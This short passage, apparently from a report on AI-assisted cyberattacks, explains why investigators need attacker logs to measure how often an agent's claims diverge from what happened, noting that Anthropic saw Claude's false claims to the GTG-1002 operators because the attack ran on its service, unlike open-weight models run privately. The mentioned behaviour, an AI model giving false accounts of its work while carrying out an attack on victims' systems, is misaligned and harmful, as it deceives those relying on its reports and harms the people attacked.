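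To calculate one, investigators would need the attacker's logs to compare everything an agent claimed with what happened on the victims' systems. Anthropic could see Claude's false claims to the GTG-1002 operators because the attack ran on Anthropic's service. When criminals run an open-weight model on their own computers, no AI company has a copy of the logs, and investigators can read them only if they seize the machines or the attackers leave the logs exposed.
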